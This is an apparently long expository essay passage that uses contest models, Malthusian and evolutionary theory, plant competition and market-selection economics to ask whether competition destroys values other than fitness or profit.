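Dissipation measures the rivals' total spending as a share of the prize's value, not of their resources. If two billionaires spend $50 between them on a $100 prize, they dissipate half its value but use almost none of their wealth. To see when rivals would spend everything they have on a contest, we need to give each one a budget and something else to spend it on.

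Suppose two rivals each have a budget *B* and effort works like lottery tickets, so *r* = 1. Each unit a rival doesn't spend on the contest is worth one point to it. A rival that spends *x* while the other spends *y* gets *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) + *B* − *x* on average. As before, each spends *V*/4 if its budget allows. Once the prize is worth four times the budget, both spend everything on the contest and have nothing left for anything else, so a larger prize can't increase their spending.

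At that point, dissipation can fall even as the rivals sacrifice everything. If the prize is worth 40*B*, they spend all they have, but their combined spending is only 5% of the prize's value.

Now suppose that what they keep is worth ln(*B* − *x*), so the less they have left, the more they mind losing another unit. Set *B* to 1. A rival should spend until *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², the benefit of a little more effort, equals 1/(1 − *x*), the loss from having a little less for everything else. When both spend the same amount, the condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = 1/(1 − *x*), and solving for *x* gives

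*x* = *V*/(*V* + 4).

| Value of the prize | Budget spent if the rest has steady value | Budget spent if the rest has logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 36 | 100% | 90% |
| 396 | 100% | 99% |

The two columns start out close together because an agent loses about the same value on both scales when it gives up the first small part of its budget. They separate because an agent with logarithmic values always keeps some of its budget for other uses, as in the earlier calculation. Economists would call those uses essential. Someone who needs a little food or sleep would keep some however large the prize, whereas someone who values every painting equally would sell the last one for a large enough prize.

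Both results depend on how decisive effort is, which *r* measures. If the other uses have steady value, the agent gives them up entirely once *V* reaches 4*B*/*r*, which is 8*B* at *r* = 0.5 and 2*B* at *r* = 2. If they have logarithmic value, the agent spends a share *rV*/(*rV* + 4) on the contest. For a prize worth 4, that share is 33% at *r* = 0.5 and 67% at *r* = 2, which still leaves a third for other uses. So whether the agent gives up everything else depends on how much the prize is worth, how decisive effort is and whether its other values are essential.

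Adding rivals doesn't necessarily make each one sacrifice more. With *r* = 1 and steady value, *n* rivals spend everything once the prize reaches *n*²*B*/(*n* − 1), which is 4 times the budget for two rivals and about 11 times for ten. Each of the ten has a smaller chance of winning and so has less reason to spend, even though they spend more in total. This doesn't fit the idea that agents give up more of their other values when they have many rivals than when they have one, at least when there is a single prize and losers keep whatever they didn't spend.

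In some contests, the loser keeps nothing. Suppose losing is fatal and the winner's only reward is to survive and enjoy what it hasn't spent. Each rival then maximises its chance of winning multiplied by its unspent budget, *B* − *x*. When two rivals both do this, each spends *rB*/(*r* + 2), which is a third of the budget at *r* = 1, half at *r* = 2 and five sixths at *r* = 10. Neither spends everything at any finite *r*, because surviving with nothing left would be worth no more to it than losing.

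A power-maximiser doesn't need anything left over, so it can spend its whole budget. At *r* = 1, a rival with the same budget but other values does best by spending 41% of it, which gives it a 29% chance of surviving. If it faced five power-maximisers in a row, with a fresh budget each time, its chance of surviving all five would be about one in 460.

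## What Malthusian and evolutionary models predict

Contest models take the number of rivals as given, but in population models it changes because successful agents leave more descendants, who then need land and food. The English economist Thomas Malthus published the best-known model of this kind in 1798, and it is the source of Alexander's idea that intense competition pushes everyone to bare subsistence.

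### Births, deaths and income

*The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, reduces the Malthusian model to three assumptions. Births rise with income, deaths fall with it, and income falls as the population grows, because land is limited and each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. When income is high, births outnumber deaths, so the population grows and income drops. When income is low, the reverse happens. Income therefore settles at the level where births equal deaths, which economists call subsistence income.

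Suppose people earn *y* pounds of wheat a day, and each year there are 25 + *y* births and 45 − *y* deaths per thousand people. At 15 pounds there are 40 births and 30 deaths, so the population grows by 1% a year and income falls. It stops falling at 10 pounds, where there are 35 births and 35 deaths. The table shows where income settles if something changes.

| Change | Daily income | Births and deaths per thousand | Life expectancy |
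|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 pounds | 35 | 29 years |
| Later marriage: 6 fewer births at every income | 13 pounds | 32 | 31 years |
| Worse sanitation: 6 more deaths at every income | 13 pounds | 38 | 26 years |
| Better farming | 10 pounds | 35 | 29 years |

If people marry later, they end up richer and live longer. Worse sanitation makes the survivors just as rich as later marriage does, but they die younger. Better farming raises income only until the population catches up, and then a larger population lives exactly as before.

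Subsistence in this sense needn't mean hunger. Clark points out that England's population was stable in both 1400 and 1650, yet an unskilled farm worker earned the equivalent of about eighteen pounds of wheat a day in 1400 and nine in 1650. Two pounds would have kept him fit for work. Custom may explain little of that difference, because plague was still killing many people in 1400, and in this model deadlier disease raises wages.

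Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, include custom directly in their model, as the share *γ* of income that parents spend on children. Each child has one parent and costs *ρ* to raise. Income per person then settles at *ρ*/*γ*, whatever the level of technology. If a child costs 5 sacks of grain and parents spend a quarter of their income on children, income settles at 20 sacks each, a quarter of which is just enough to raise one child. If parents spent only a fifth, it would settle at 25.

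### A test on old incomes

Ashraf and Galor tested whether better technology produced more people rather than richer people. They used the time since a region took up farming as a stand-in for its level of technology, because early farmers had a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. In the year 1500, among 31 countries with income data, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.34% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per person. For 1% more productive land, the figures were 0.58% and 0.04%. They found much the same pattern for the years 1 and 1000.

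The effects on income were too small to distinguish from zero, but there were too few countries to rule out a moderate effect. The margin of error on the 0.16% estimate runs from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.4%. The income figures are also partly guesswork. They come from the economist Angus Maddison, and Wu (2015) suspects in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* that he may have assumed a Malthusian world when he estimated them. Later researchers found that income per person doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500, though Italy and Spain stagnated or declined.

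### Bread and flowers

Wu accepts that most people stayed poor until the Industrial Revolution but doesn't think Malthus explained why. He objects that people enjoy many things that have little effect on births or deaths. He calls those things "flowers" and the goods that feed a growing population "bread".

If a village finds a better way to make bread, its population grows until each person has as much bread as before. The land is now more crowded, so each person has fewer flowers and is worse off. If the village instead finds a better way to grow flowers, the population doesn't grow, so everyone keeps the extra flowers. A new fashion for flowers has a similar effect. People buy less bread, so the population shrinks and the remaining villagers have more land each, but only because others died sooner or were never born.

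In Wu's model, living standards eventually grow at the rate *β*(*g*_B − *g*_A), where *β* is the share of spending on flowers, *g*_B is the growth rate of flower productivity and *g*_A is the growth rate of bread productivity. If people spend half their income on flowers, and flower productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than bread productivity, living standards rise by 65% in a thousand years and about 148-fold in ten thousand.

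English data from before 1800 show this division between necessities and luxuries. Wu found that the price of barley and oats, the staple foods of the poor, accounted for nearly all of the effect of wages on births and deaths, though the two crops made up only a tenth of the economy. Cheaper wheat, beef, cotton or candles hardly affected population growth, so they could make people permanently better off. He also cites estimates that tea, coffee and sugar were worth at least 16% of income to the English by the late eighteenth century, whereas potatoes accounted for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900. DeLong, in *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, likewise argues that the pre-modern Malthusian trap applied to necessities but not to luxuries or culture.

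Wu argues that selection between groups kept flowers from making everybody rich thousands of years ago. People move from places with plenty of bread to places with plenty of flowers, because life is better there. They bring their skills and tastes, so bread-growing spreads and the love of flowers gets diluted. Conquest can have the same effect. After Rome fell, Europeans lost the recipe for the waterproof cement the Romans had used in baths and aqueducts, and didn't recover it until the thirteenth century.

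Pre-modern cities fit this pattern. In northern Europe between 1600 and 1650, deaths in cities exceeded births by 0.33% of the urban population a year, yet the cities grew by 0.32% a year because people moved in from the countryside. But crowding and disease could have produced the same figures without any competition between bread and flowers. Wu also says there are hardly any data on migration over longer distances.

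Wu calculates that a small amount of this selection could have cancelled a productivity advantage for flowers of up to 0.078 percentage points a year. But one of his assumptions looks too strong, because it implies that doubling everyone's bread would make the population grow by about 7% a year. That is impossible if, as Clark reports, birth rates have never been much above 60 per thousand. If population growth responds only a third as strongly, the threshold falls to 0.054 percentage points, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Wu also simulated a hundred regions in which people adopted only skills better than their own, and living standards still showed no upward trend under a wide range of assumptions.

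If Wu is right, competition between individuals and competition between groups can favour opposite behaviour. People in a village buy flowers to attract partners, and anyone who refuses may have more food but fail to find a partner. Selection between villages, however, favours villages that spend less on flowers.

### How long the long run takes

The historian Bret Devereaux writes in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that the model's logic is sound but people misuse it. When he writes that ordinary people lived better under the Roman Empire than in Sparta, readers reply that the difference can't have mattered, because a better society would soon have had a larger population that was just as miserable.

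Devereaux answers that "soon" can mean many centuries. Farming populations grew slowly, and a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before they reached the limit. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, so farmers never spent long at that limit. After industrialization, birth rates fell as countries grew richer, which is the opposite of what Malthus assumed. Devereaux expects world population to peak at around 10.5 billion this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

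How much this weakens the model depends on how strongly births and deaths respond to income. In the wheat example, if doubling the population cuts income by about 30%, half of any gain disappears in roughly 70 years. If births and deaths respond only a tenth as strongly, the same loss takes about 700 years, which is longer than most states last. Wu notes that income and population growth were only weakly related in England, which supports the slower estimate.

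Devereaux also agrees with Wu that many comforts don't lead to more births. One family might eat 3,000 calories a day in a plastered house with a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct. Another might eat the same amount in a thatched mud hut with no pottery. In a model that counts only food, the two families are equally well off.

### The rats and their art

In Alexander's thought experiment, rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their free time making art. They multiply until there are ten thousand of them and some of each generation starve. Then a sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. A smaller share of its members die, and eventually no rat makes art.

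The Malthusian model predicts that the island will fill up, but not that the rats will stop making art. Once the island is full, the average rat leaves just enough young to replace itself, but it may still have free time. Art disappears only if making it reduces the number of surviving young, the young take after their parents, and the artists share their food supply with the sect. If the artists raise 2% fewer surviving young than the sect in each generation, their numbers relative to the sect's halve about every 34 generations. If they make art at night, when they couldn't find food anyway, they may raise just as many young as the sect does.

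Art might also help a rat find a mate. Wu compares human luxuries to the peacock's tail, which uses up food and shrinks the population but helps its owner breed. Members of a sect that gave up art might then live longer but have fewer young. If no such sect ever appeared, the rats could keep making art indefinitely, with a smaller population but as much food each as before.

Alexander adds a case that is harder to answer, in which some rats limit themselves to two young per couple to prevent overcrowding and are swamped by faster breeders. The same could happen to villagers who become richer by marrying late. They keep their higher income only if they can stop faster-breeding neighbours from taking over the land.

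### Roots, seeds and tree trunks

Plants and animals face trade-offs even when selection depends only on the number of descendants they leave. An animal can't use the same food both to grow and to produce young, and one that has many young now may not live to breed again. Biologists call the resulting pattern of growth, survival and reproduction a life history.

Fransson, Brännström and Franklin (2020), in *A tree's quest for light*, calculated the best life history for a tree that starts in the shade of a forest. They scored each way of growing by the seeds it would produce in each year, multiplied by the tree's chance of still being alive. The best tree first widens its crown, then grows upwards, then widens its crown again in the light near the top. After that it stops growing and puts everything into seeds. A tree that always grew in whatever way was fastest at the moment could get stuck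 below the canopy. Growth and survival count in this model only because they lead to seeds, so the best tree balances several means to one end rather than several independent values.

Competition can shift this balance in a way that leaves every competitor worse off. *Competitive games among plants*, a page by the ecologist Caroline Farrior, describes a 2001 experiment in which Gersani and colleagues grew soybeans in either separate or shared pots, with the same resources per plant. The plants that shared a pot grew more fine roots and put less into seeds. The extra roots benefited the individual plant by taking water and nutrients that a neighbour would otherwise have used, but they left the group with fewer seeds.

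Trees compete in the same way on a larger scale. Iwasa, Cohen and Leon, in *Tree height and crown shape, as results of competitive games*, stress that leaves shade only those below them. A tree therefore gains by being a little taller than its neighbours, but if they all grow equally tall, each gets the same light as before and has a trunk to maintain. Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, describe the height of the world's vegetation as the inefficient result of such arms races.

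Farrior shows that competition for height can end in two very different ways. Suppose each tree gets 50 units of energy when all are the same height, and a trunk of *h* metres uses *h*²/20 units. If the trees share all their light, being a metre taller than the neighbours might bring in 4 more units. An extra metre uses about *h*/10 units, so a tree gains by outgrowing its neighbours until it reaches 40 metres. But at 32 metres the trunk uses all 50 units, leaving none for seeds.

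Now suppose each tree has some space to itself, so that its upper leaves partly shade its own lower ones. An extra metre of height then brings in only 2 units, half as much as before. The trees stop growing at 20 metres, where each trunk uses 20 units and leaves 30 for seeds. They would have 50 for seeds if they could all stay at ground level, so competition uses up two fifths of what they could have put into seeds, but no more.

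Competition can be more intense where resources are more plentiful. In a forest, plentiful resources support more trees and give each one more energy to outgrow its neighbours. *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution*, a simulation study, found that trees on poor soil evolved wider and less top-heavy crowns, probably because fewer trees grew there and they competed less for light. Alexander, by contrast, expects abundance to relax competition, as a whale carcass does for the animals that find it.

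### Costs too small to matter

Selection also has little effect on traits that reduce reproduction only very slightly, because chance also affects how many young an animal leaves. For example, lightning may kill a careful animal before it breeds. Geneticists measure the role of chance by effective population size, *N*, the size of an idealised breeding population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. This number is usually well below the number of animals alive, since some leave many young and others leave none.

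Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so the population has 2*N* copies. A new variant that makes no difference to survival or breeding has a 1/(2*N*) chance of eventually replacing all the others by luck alone. If each copy raises its carrier's expected number of young by a fraction *s*, a formula due to the geneticist Motoo Kimura puts the chance at

(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)).

Suppose a population has a value that lowers fitness, and a new variant removes the value and restores the lost fitness. The table gives the variant's chance of taking over when *N* is 10,000, a common estimate for humans over most of their history.

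| Cost that the variant saves | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.0005% | 1 in 18,100 |
| 0.005% | 1 in 8,600 |
| 0.05% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 100 |

The threshold, 1/(2*N*), is 0.005%, or one child fewer for every 10,000 parents who would otherwise have two surviving children each. Compared with luck alone, a variant without the value is hardly more likely to take over the population if the value reduces the number of surviving children by a tenth of the threshold, but twenty times as likely if the reduction is ten times the threshold.

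So the claim that competition removes *every* value that reduces fitness is too strong for small populations. Values that reduce fitness only slightly can still be lost, because variants without them keep arising and one may eventually take over by chance. The rats get little protection, since losing an hour of foraging a day would probably reduce their fitness by far more than 0.005%. Larger populations also give less protection, since the threshold is a hundred thousand times lower with an effective size of one billion.

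### Tastes that rivals can see

Selection can also favour agents who want something other than success, as in the example of the two bakeries. That example, which draws on a result Heifetz and colleagues published in 2007, also shows that such selection can have downsides.

An owner who valued each loaf at $3 on top of its price earned $1,800 instead of $1,600, because her rival knew about it and baked less. Suppose other owners inherit or copy the tastes of those who earn most. As this taste spreads, owners who have it increasingly compete with each other. It settles at $2.40 a loaf, where no owner could earn more with a stronger or weaker taste. Each then bakes 480 loaves, sells them at $2.40 and earns $1,152. Selection for profit has therefore produced owners who care about feeding people and earn less than the $1,600 each would make if both cared only about money.

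This depends on whether an owner's rival can tell what she wants. If he thinks she cares only about money, he bakes his usual 400 loaves. She bakes 550, the price falls to $2.50, and she earns $1,375, which is $225 less than if she cared only about money. If nobody can ever observe her taste, selection will remove it.

Some of her taste survives even if her rival only sometimes finds out about it. Suppose he finds out half the time, and she can tell when he has. If he wants only money, her most profitable taste is about $1.41 a loaf. If he finds out one time in ten, it is about 27 cents. Heifetz and colleagues likewise found that pure payoff-maximisers need not take over when agents can observe each other's preferences only imperfectly.

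Pretence is a bigger problem, because an owner who only pretended to love baking could earn $2,025 once her rival had cut back, which is more than the sincere owner earns. Pretenders would then multiply until nobody believed them. The taste therefore has to be hard to fake, perhaps because it shows in years of conduct or on a person's face.

Which values survive depends on how agents compete. Bakers who compete on how many loaves they make gain from a taste that makes rivals bake less. Shops that compete on price often follow each other's increases, so an owner known to dislike undercutting people might earn more. Neither kind of competition protects a value that rivals ignore, such as a private love of music.

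### Choosing whom to deal with

In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found a different way for values to survive. They assumed that nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, but that people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance.

Take the two cafés that share a beach, where clearing a share *x* of its half costs a café 125*x*² dollars and brings each café 100*x* dollars. Now suppose there are many such beaches, where nearly every owner clears a share *y*, and a few owners with a new trait clear *x*. Let *σ* be the probability that an owner with the trait has a neighbour who shares it because of selective matching. Her average income is

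100*x* + 100(*σx* + (1 − *σ*)*y*) − 125*x*²,

which is highest when *x* = 0.4(1 + *σ*). Once everyone clears that share, no owner with a different habit can do better.

| Selective matching, *σ* | Share of the beach cleared | Daily income per café |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $60 |
| 0.25 | 50% | $69 |
| 0.5 | 60% | $75 |
| 1 | 80% | $80 |

Alger and Weibull proved a general version of this result. Selection favours people who are partly selfish and partly moral, in the sense that they consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. The weight they give to this consideration equals *σ*. When people meet entirely at random, *σ* is zero and selection favours purely selfish people.

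Relatives provide the clearest case of selective matching. If a child inherits a rare trait from one parent, each sibling has about a one-in-two chance of sharing it, so *σ* is about a half between siblings. *σ* can also be above zero where people settle near their parents, marry within their religion or look for business partners with similar habits. It falls if selfish people can easily join the same circles, since a village of honest traders attracts cheats, just as Wu's flower village attracts people who grow bread.

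Selective matching also requires the benefits of good conduct to stay within the group. Suppose there are many lakes, each with a thousand fish farms, and farmers who run filters tend to live on the same lakes. If a farmer who runs a filter has on average 300 more filtering neighbours than a polluter, cleaner water earns him an extra $300 a month, slightly more than the $299 he loses by running his filter.

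This can't work if the whole world shares one lake. Everyone gets the same water, so a farmer who filters always earns $299 less than one who doesn't, whoever he associates with. Greenhouse gases pose the same problem, as would an AI system that could kill everyone, because cautious people can't separate themselves from the climate change or extinction risk that others create.

Defenders of selective matching reply that who deals with whom still has some effect when many people share a benefit, though seemingly a weaker one than in pairs. People who share a lake may also have other dealings in which they can choose their partners. For instance, farmers who filter could refuse to trade with those who pollute. Filtering would then pay if the boycott cost each polluter more than $299 a month and the farmers who filter were willing to bear their own share of the lost trade.

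## Whether markets remove firms that pursue more than profit

Markets select among firms roughly as Alexander's island selects among rats. A firm that can't cover its costs closes, and its customers go elsewhere. Alexander's clothing manufacturer wants to pay his workers more but thinks he would go bankrupt if he did. Whether he is right depends on how much a firm can spend on values other than profit before it fails, and how soon it fails if it spends more.

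### Prices that leave nothing over

Suppose a shirt costs $10 to make. Cloth and wages come to $7, and the other $3 pays for the machine, including a normal return on the money invested in it. Under perfect competition, shirts sell for $10. At $11 new firms would enter until the price fell, and at $9 firms would leave until it rose. A manufacturer who pays his workers $1 more per shirt therefore loses $1 on each one. If he sells 10,000 shirts a month and has $100,000 in savings, he can pay the extra wages for ten months.

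A firm that earns only the normal return can still have some slack. If 50 cents of the $3 is the return on the manufacturer's own money, he could give that up and pay his workers 50 cents more for as long as he liked. He would have less to live on, but the firm would still cover its other costs. A manufacturer who had borrowed the money couldn't do this, because he would have to pay his lenders interest.

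*Perfect Competition* describes ride-sharing and the dollar auction as "super-perfect" competition, in which firms can't freely enter or leave and together produce more than they would with free entry and exit. Mowshowitz thinks airlines have sometimes been in this position too. Suppose too many manufacturers have bought shirt-making machines they can't resell, and the price of a shirt falls to $9. A firm that closes loses the whole $3 per shirt it spent on its machine, while a firm that keeps going recovers $2 of it, so all the firms keep going even though they lose money.

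Mowshowitz concludes that these firms have no slack, but whether they do depends on how they paid for their machines. A manufacturer who paid cash could give his workers an extra $1 per shirt and still cover his running costs until the machine wore out. At $9 a shirt, neither he nor his rivals could then afford a replacement. As machines wear out and firms leave, the price rises back towards $10, unless newcomers who hope for later profits keep arriving.

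### From positive profits to maximum profits

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists could predict which firms would survive even if the owners had no idea what they were doing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, though none of them chose it for the petrol.

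To survive, a firm needs "realized positive profits", which needn't be the largest profits it could have made. It has to do better than its actual competitors, so if they are all inefficient, it can be inefficient too. A firm can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise have been lucky, whether its owners were ruthless or generous.

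Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that a business that acts as if it were maximising its returns will prosper and gain resources to expand. Any other business, he argued, will tend to lose resources and can keep going only with money from outside. He used this argument to defend the usual assumption that firms maximise profits. Blume and Easley (2002) quote it at length in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*.

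In Alchian's version of the argument, a manufacturer with sluggish rivals can pay his workers more than he has to, but in Friedman's he can't do so for long, because a firm that pays less will outgrow him. The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should start from selection and work out what it implies. Several later did, and often found that selection did not lead to profit maximisation.

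### Hurting a rival more than yourself

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's claim can fail when firms are large enough to affect each other. A firm that gives up some profit becomes less likely to survive, but if doing so costs its rivals even more, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

In the example of the two bakeries with free ingredients, profit-maximising owners bake 400 loaves and earn $1,600 each. Suppose each also owes $1,000 in rent, which leaves $600. Now one owner bakes 600 loaves while the other stays at 400. The extra loaves cut the price from $4 to $2, so she takes in $1,200 and he takes in $800. She can still pay her rent, but he is $200 short. His most profitable response is to cut back to 300 loaves, but he then takes in $900 and is still $100 short.

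He can avoid falling behind her only by baking 600 loaves too. The price then drops to zero, and neither can pay the rent. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, call this Schaffer's paradox. They imagine a company that gives a bonus to whichever of its two plant managers makes more profit. Each manager can be sure not to be beaten by producing half the quantity at which the price falls to cost. When both do so, the company makes no profit.

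The damage is smaller if the products differ. Suppose an extra hundred loaves lowers the baker's own price by $1 but her rival's by only 50 cents. Two profit-maximisers would then each earn $2,304 before rent, and two owners determined not to be beaten would each earn $1,800.

Schipper (2005) set out to prove Friedman's claim in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* but arrived at a model in which it is false. Some firms in the model copy the output of whichever firm did best in the previous round, and the rest choose the most profitable output given what the others produced. In the long run the copiers earn more, because they settle on high output and the other firms respond by producing less.

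These models offer little protection for other values. As in the earlier bakery example, selection favours an owner who loves feeding people over one who wants shorter hours, but it can also favour one who enjoys crushing rivals. Firms end up pursuing a lead over rivals instead of profit, which can leave even less money for anything else.

### Keeping money in reserve

Bad luck can also make a profitable firm fail. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled firms whose earnings rise and fall at random and which fail when their capital runs out. An owner who maximises profit, meaning the value today of all future payouts, builds up capital to a certain level and pays out everything above it, because beyond that level investors gain more from a payout than from a slightly safer firm. Dutta and Radner proved that such a firm is certain to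 fail eventually, since its capital never grows past that level and a long enough run of losses will wipe it out.

A firm that pays out less than it earns on average may survive forever. If its average yearly earnings are *m*, their variance is *s*, its starting capital is *y* and it pays out *w* a year, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

Suppose a bakery chain earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and starts with $500,000. If it pays out $20,000 a year, it has an 86% chance of lasting forever. At $60,000 the chance is 63%, at $90,000 it is 22%, and at $100,000 it is zero.

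The formula doesn't depend on who receives the money, so a dollar spent on shorter hours for the staff affects the chain's survival exactly as a dollar of dividends does. The owner still has to satisfy her investors, but Dutta and Radner show that a firm with unusually good prospects can do that and have money left over. If each dollar invested could yield payouts worth $1.50 today, and investors can get only $1.20 elsewhere, she can spend the other 30 cents as she likes.

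She could spend this slack on safety or higher wages, but it makes the firm more likely to last only if she leaves it in the reserve. The firms most likely to survive in this model are those that hoard their reserves, so selection again favours a goal about as narrow as profit, although it permits broader ones.

Dutta and Radner found one case in which Friedman's argument works. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would never fund an owner with other aims. They also note that takeovers could remove managers who pile up cash, unless a takeover costs too much. Their proof that profit-maximising firms all eventually fail concerns the very long run. If those firms lasted two hundred years on average, they could still drive a rival out of business in ten.

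### Growing out of profits

In Blume and Easley's main model, there is no bad luck and nobody can borrow, so a firm can grow only by reinvesting what it earns. Friedman is right in this model that only the most profitable firms survive, provided they use the same technology and their owners are equally patient. But patience can make up for lower profits, as it did for Ann in the orchard. An owner who reinvests 98% of her revenue at a 7% return grows by about 4.9% a year, while one who reinvests 95% at a 10% return grows by 4.5%.

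As with the traders in the earlier models, owners' tastes don't affect their survival, so an owner who gives her share of the profits to a hospital should last as long as one who spends it on yachts. She could even spend it on higher wages, and her firm would grow as fast as before as long as she cut her own consumption to pay for them rather than reinvesting less. Other values fare better here than in Schaffer's model or Dutta and Radner's, because a firm can keep up with ruthless rivals indefinitely, but the owner can spend on those values only what she would otherwise have consumed.

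Blume and Easley show that a market of surviving profit-maximisers needn't be efficient, though Friedman's followers usually inferred that it would be. Suppose four potteries make cups and saucers, which people want to use together. The table shows what each pottery gets from 100 units of clay, using the proportions from one of Blume and Easley's examples.

| Pottery | Cups | Saucers |
|---|---|---|
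| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 100 |
| C | 90 | 15 |
| D | 30 | 70 |

If A gets 30 units of clay and B gets 70, together they make about 33 cups and 73 saucers, more of both than D makes from the same 100 units. They can outdo C in the same way. Yet if people have little use for a cup without a saucer, C and D can drive out A and B. When A grows, there are so many cups that their price collapses, so A makes a loss and shrinks. Then B grows, and the same happens with saucers. These swings seem to harm the two specialists most. Blume and Easley found that if only C and D were in the market, a newcomer with A's technology would lose everything even if it started with a third of all the capital.

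C and D survive because of their mix of products, whatever their owners care about. Wasteful potteries can survive in such a market, and a generous owner would survive only if her pottery happened to have the right mix of products.

Adding investors doesn't restore Friedman's conclusion. If everyone predicts returns correctly, less profitable firms never get any money. But when some investors are mistaken, their money can keep a less profitable firm open. In one example, an investor always puts an eighth of his wealth into a firm that produces 20% less than a rival from the same input. A second investor expects the prices that would hold if everybody were right. Unless the second starts with more than 99.94% of all the wealth, the first always stays in the market and ends up with between about 29% and 62% of the wealth. Someone who knowingly funds a less profitable firm for its workers' sake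 could also keep it open, but she would have to save more than other investors to keep her wealth from falling behind theirs.

### Firms with several goals

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. The firm has targets for production, stock, sales, market share and profit, and it attends to them one at a time, looking for results that are good enough. Members of the coalition usually get somewhat more than they would need to stay. This surplus, which Cyert and March called organisational slack, builds up in good years, and the firm can cut it in bad ones.

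Organisational slack therefore works like Dutta and Radner's reserve, except that the firm holds some of it as easier hours and comfortable budgets. It makes room for other values and helps the firm survive, but only because the firm can cut it when times are hard.

A charitable foundation can protect its aims more firmly, because nobody can take over a company it controls. J. C. Jacobsen, who founded the Danish brewery Carlsberg, set up a foundation for science in 1876 and later left his brewery to it. The foundation still controls the company, whose profits have paid for research for well over a century. Blume and Easley's model would predict this, since the foundation mostly gives away dividends that other shareholders would have spent on themselves. Carlsberg is weaker evidence about companies that accept lower profits for the sake of their staff, and one survivor doesn't show how many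 such companies failed.

### Employers who discriminate

Competition can also threaten bad values. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that an employer who refuses to hire black workers should be at a disadvantage, because he is pursuing something other than profit. If prejudice lowers the wages of equally good black workers, a rival who cares only about money can hire them, charge slightly less and take his customers.

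Sociologists and economists have tested this on real firms. In 2004 the sociologist Devah Pager and her colleagues sent white, black and Latino testers with matching CVs to apply for jobs at 170 firms in New York. White applicants were more than twice as likely as black ones to get a callback, and nearly a quarter of the firms treated black applicants worse. In *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, Pager (2016) checked which firms were still open six years after the test. According to Pacific Standard's *Racist Hiring Practices Hurt Employers Too*, 36% of the firms that discriminated had failed, against 17% of the others.

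At those rates, the number of discriminating firms would halve relative to the others about every 16 years if no new firms opened. That is fast by the standards of the music-loving herders, but slow for someone looking for work. The estimate is rough, because if about 40 of the firms discriminated, the 19-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3 to 35 points. The test probably also mislabelled some firms, since callbacks depend partly on chance.

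It is also unclear whether prejudice caused the failures. IndustryWeek's *Companies That Discriminate Fail (Eventually)* reports that the difference remained after Pager controlled for company size, but the six years included the financial crisis, when weaker firms may have been more likely to fail than usual. FEE, a free-market organisation, suggests that firms that discriminate may hire on gut feeling and fail because they hire badly in general. Similarly to Pager, Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner found in 2014, as IndustryWeek also notes, that firms with fewer female employees than their industry's average tend to have lower survival rates.

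Discrimination has nevertheless lasted among very successful firms. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 made-up job applications to 108 of the largest US employers. On average, employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names, and the standard deviation of this gap across companies was 1.9 points. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about one company in six would have a gap above 4 points.

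This is consistent with Becker's argument, because competition penalizes a prejudice according to how much it costs the firm, not how unfair it is. A large company with plenty of good applicants may lose very little by ignoring some of them. Likewise, a firm may keep doing something decent for a very long time if it costs little.

### How large a cost a firm can carry

Differences in productivity give an idea of how much inefficiency can persist in a market. Syverson compared American factories within narrowly defined manufacturing industries and found that, on average, the factory at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. *Dispersion in Dispersion* reports a gap of about four to one in output per worker, which also depends on how many machines each worker has.

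A factory at the 10th percentile of productivity spends nearly twice as much to make each unit as one at the 90th, so under perfect competition it would have to close. Syverson reports that such differences persist and that researchers have found them almost everywhere they have looked. The factory at the 90th percentile could therefore devote almost half of its inputs to something else and still match the one at the 10th, which stays in business.

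Some of the gap may not be real, because a factory that makes better shirts or faces little competition can charge more and so survive with lower measured output. The less productive factories also aren't necessarily the kinder ones, since many may just have bad managers. The figures show how much cost some firms can carry, but not what they spent the money on.

Baily (1992) points out that American factories, even highly productive ones, close very often. This weakens selection, because an owner who gives up a little productivity for something else may add only slightly to the risk of closure that every factory already faces.

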